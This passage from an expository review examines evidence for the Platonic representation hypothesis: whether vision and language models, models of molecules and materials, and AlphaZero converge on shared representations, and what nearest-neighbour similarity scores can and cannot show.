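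Comparing only ten neighbours out of 15 million is a strict test, but pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the score for vision and language stayed about the same for collections of any size. In a collection of a million items, the trend towards greater agreement in stronger language models disappeared when they counted ten neighbours but remained when they counted the nearest 1%.

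Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived their correction is agreement about fairly broad groups.

Two networks that receive the same picture can agree more easily than a pair in which one receives only a caption, because captions omit so much. Koepke and colleagues therefore gave the language models longer descriptions of ImageNet pictures, up to 500 words each. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between vision and language, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. On representational similarity analysis, that agreement then reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision networks. Missing information therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although even 500 words can't convey everything in a photograph.

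Most of the agreement came from very few directions of variation. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers used only the three strongest directions in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Networks of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so these were not just noise. This may be related to Chen and Bonner's finding that many networks share a few dimensions.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse arrangement of the world but organise the details differently. Their ImageNet results don't fit this conclusion perfectly. Among pictures of a single category, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision networks. For the arrangement of whole categories, it was about 84% of the agreement between the least similar pair of vision networks. On this measure, vision and language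 models did not clearly agree less about the details within a category than about the broad arrangement. The results from the larger collections are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

They also questioned pairing each picture with just one caption, because a photograph has many possible captions and a caption such as "a cow on a beach" fits many photographs. The scores fell when they added more captions for each picture or more pictures for each caption. They treat this mainly as a flaw in the score, which can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how many similar items each set contains. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also used many-to-many pairings but reached a more favourable conclusion, that vision and language models share common ground that reflects subtle distinctions people make.

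### Newer language models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia pairs from the original survey. Among models stronger than those in that survey, similarity to the vision network DINOv2 levelled off when they measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning. If competence drives convergence, it should have kept rising. The old trend line predicted the newer models' similarity less well than their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of strength, which are closer to plain text prediction.

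*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Wikipedia captions are partly to blame. Many are short, and they often don't describe the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and similarity to DINOv3 was 0.66 with the detailed descriptions in a dataset called DOCCI, and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length.

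The correlation was even higher for a science test, at 0.73, but was not significant for a test of mathematical problems. This difference makes sense if vision and language models converge on facts about things that appear in pictures. It also means that a language model's similarity to a vision network is not a general measure of its capability.

Herbst and colleagues also provide reference points for the nearest-neighbour score, all with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

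| Models compared | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated representations | About 0.01 |
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions | Up to 0.143 |
| Vision and language, detailed captions | Above 0.3 |
| Two language models, Wikipedia captions | About 0.5 |
| Two vision networks, Wikipedia pictures | Up to 0.538 |

With good captions, some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored higher than CLIP's picture and text encoders. This is possible because CLIP's training rewards it for placing a picture near its own caption, which doesn't require the other pictures and captions to have the same neighbours. A newer system trained on pictures and text together did score higher than the separate models.

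These results restore the trend for newer language models, but only at the original scale of 1,024 items, so the agreement is still of the coarse kind that Koepke and colleagues accept. The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which vision and language models come to place broadly similar things near one another. Stronger language models do this more than weaker ones when the captions are good. There is little evidence so far that vision and language models are approaching a single detailed representation.

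### What the agreement is about

Huh and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that different senses can carry different information and that this may limit how far representations can converge. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. In January 2026, before these re-analyses, co-author Phillip Isola told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the field thought the hypothesis was obvious and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

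Another criticism accepts the measurements but disputes what the models are converging on. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics concerns only the relations between observations, and that the endpoint in Huh and colleagues' proof is a measure of how often things occur together in the data. Two networks can both learn that cows often occur near grass without either modelling the reality behind the data. If the data came from a country where cows usually live in barns, the networks could converge equally well on a different association.

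The human-data confound applies here too. A vision network and a language model could both group weddings together because people photograph and write about weddings as a kind of event. Their agreement would then partly reflect how people categorise events, even though neither model learned from the other.

The score involves no human judgements of similarity. Two models could share eight neighbours out of ten even if people would have chosen different ones, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can share features that people can't see. Some distinctions that people make might also appear in only one of the two models. To test human-likeness, researchers need to compare the models with people, as the odd-one-out studies do.

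### Molecules and materials

Models of molecules and materials allow a test that involves much less human language. Chemists can describe the same molecule in several ways, such as a string of symbols ("CCO" for ethanol in one common notation) or a list of atoms with their positions in space. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Most of them work with molecules, materials or proteins, and a few are ordinary large language models.

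Models that received strings were noticeably similar to models that received the positions of atoms, more so than the vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' survey were to each other. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so a string contained nearly all the relevant information about them. Huh and colleagues' proof assumes that observations lose no information, and these strings therefore come much closer to meeting that condition than ordinary captions do.

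Many of the models had one main task, to predict the energy of a material and the forces between its atoms. The better they predicted energy, the more their representations resembled that of UMA Medium, the best model in the survey. Researchers had trained UMA on five datasets covering both molecules and materials, while most of the others had learned from materials alone. UMA Medium is also many times larger than most of them, so the representation they were approaching may not be due to its broader training. The models that converged had much the same narrow task, so a wider range of tasks can't have caused the convergence.

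One exception suggests that breadth of training may matter. MACE-OFF, a model trained only on molecules, predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representation differed from those of the other strong models, which resembled the Orb V3 family. On a more varied set of molecules, it did much worse than Orb V3. A model can evidently do well on a limited range of inputs with an unusual representation. But this is a single case, and the models also differed in design and data.

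Models with different designs trained on the same materials were usually more alike than models with the same design trained on different materials. This suggests that the models picked up the peculiarities of their datasets along with whatever physics they learned. Most of the data came from simulations that use the same approximate theory of how electrons behave, so the models could also share that theory's errors.

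Edamadaka and colleagues got different results when they gave models trained mainly on materials a set of large, unfamiliar molecules. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information and lacked details needed to tell these molecules apart. The models also now clustered by network design instead of by training data, perhaps because each type of network relied on its built-in assumptions when what it had learned from the data no longer applied.

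The models agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules than on the materials when measured by the overall arrangement of items, but less when measured by which items were nearest neighbours. A high similarity score can mean that the models have all learned the same thing or that they have all failed to learn the same thing. For example, two networks trained without images of beaches might agree closely on the cow photograph because neither could represent a beach. Researchers therefore need to measure performance on the same inputs before treating agreement as a sign of shared knowledge.

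### Chess without human games

Atoms and energies are hard to compare with ordinary human concepts. Chess is better suited to such comparisons because people have spent centuries developing a vocabulary for it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than any person.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at different points in training. Many of these concepts became accurately predictable from the network, although nothing in the training had rewarded AlphaZero for thinking or playing like a person. Many of them appeared while its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

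AlphaZero's chess concepts are some of the best evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts without copying them from human data. Its task was narrow, since it only had to play one game, but playing that game well requires evaluating a huge variety of positions, and a concept like king safety is useful in most of them.

The evidence has two limits. First, AlphaZero did not have to discover the most basic human concepts, because its designers gave it the rules and a board already divided into squares and pieces. Chess is also a human invention with exact rules, so players who want to win have much the same reasons to care about the king. A photograph of a beach doesn't come divided into objects, and people may look at it with different goals. Second, the probes could not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge was unlike ours.

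*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for that other part. The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. They then used its training history to select complex positions, and searched its internal activity for concepts they had not specified in advance. They collected positions that illustrated each concept.

The researchers had four of the world's top grandmasters study these examples to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. The researchers concluded that people can, so at least some of the concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked can be learned by humans. But four players are a very small sample, and ordinary players might not have understood the same positions.

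The researchers found only some of AlphaZero's concepts, and a study that teaches concepts through examples is likely to favour those that people can learn, so it can't show how many others a grandmaster would fail to understand. The paper also attributes some of the differences between AlphaZero and people to their aims. AlphaZero learned to evaluate a position on the assumption that both sides will play as well as possible, whereas a person may prefer a plan that is easier to carry out or that creates problems for a particular opponent. The two therefore have reasons to group positions differently, even in the same game.
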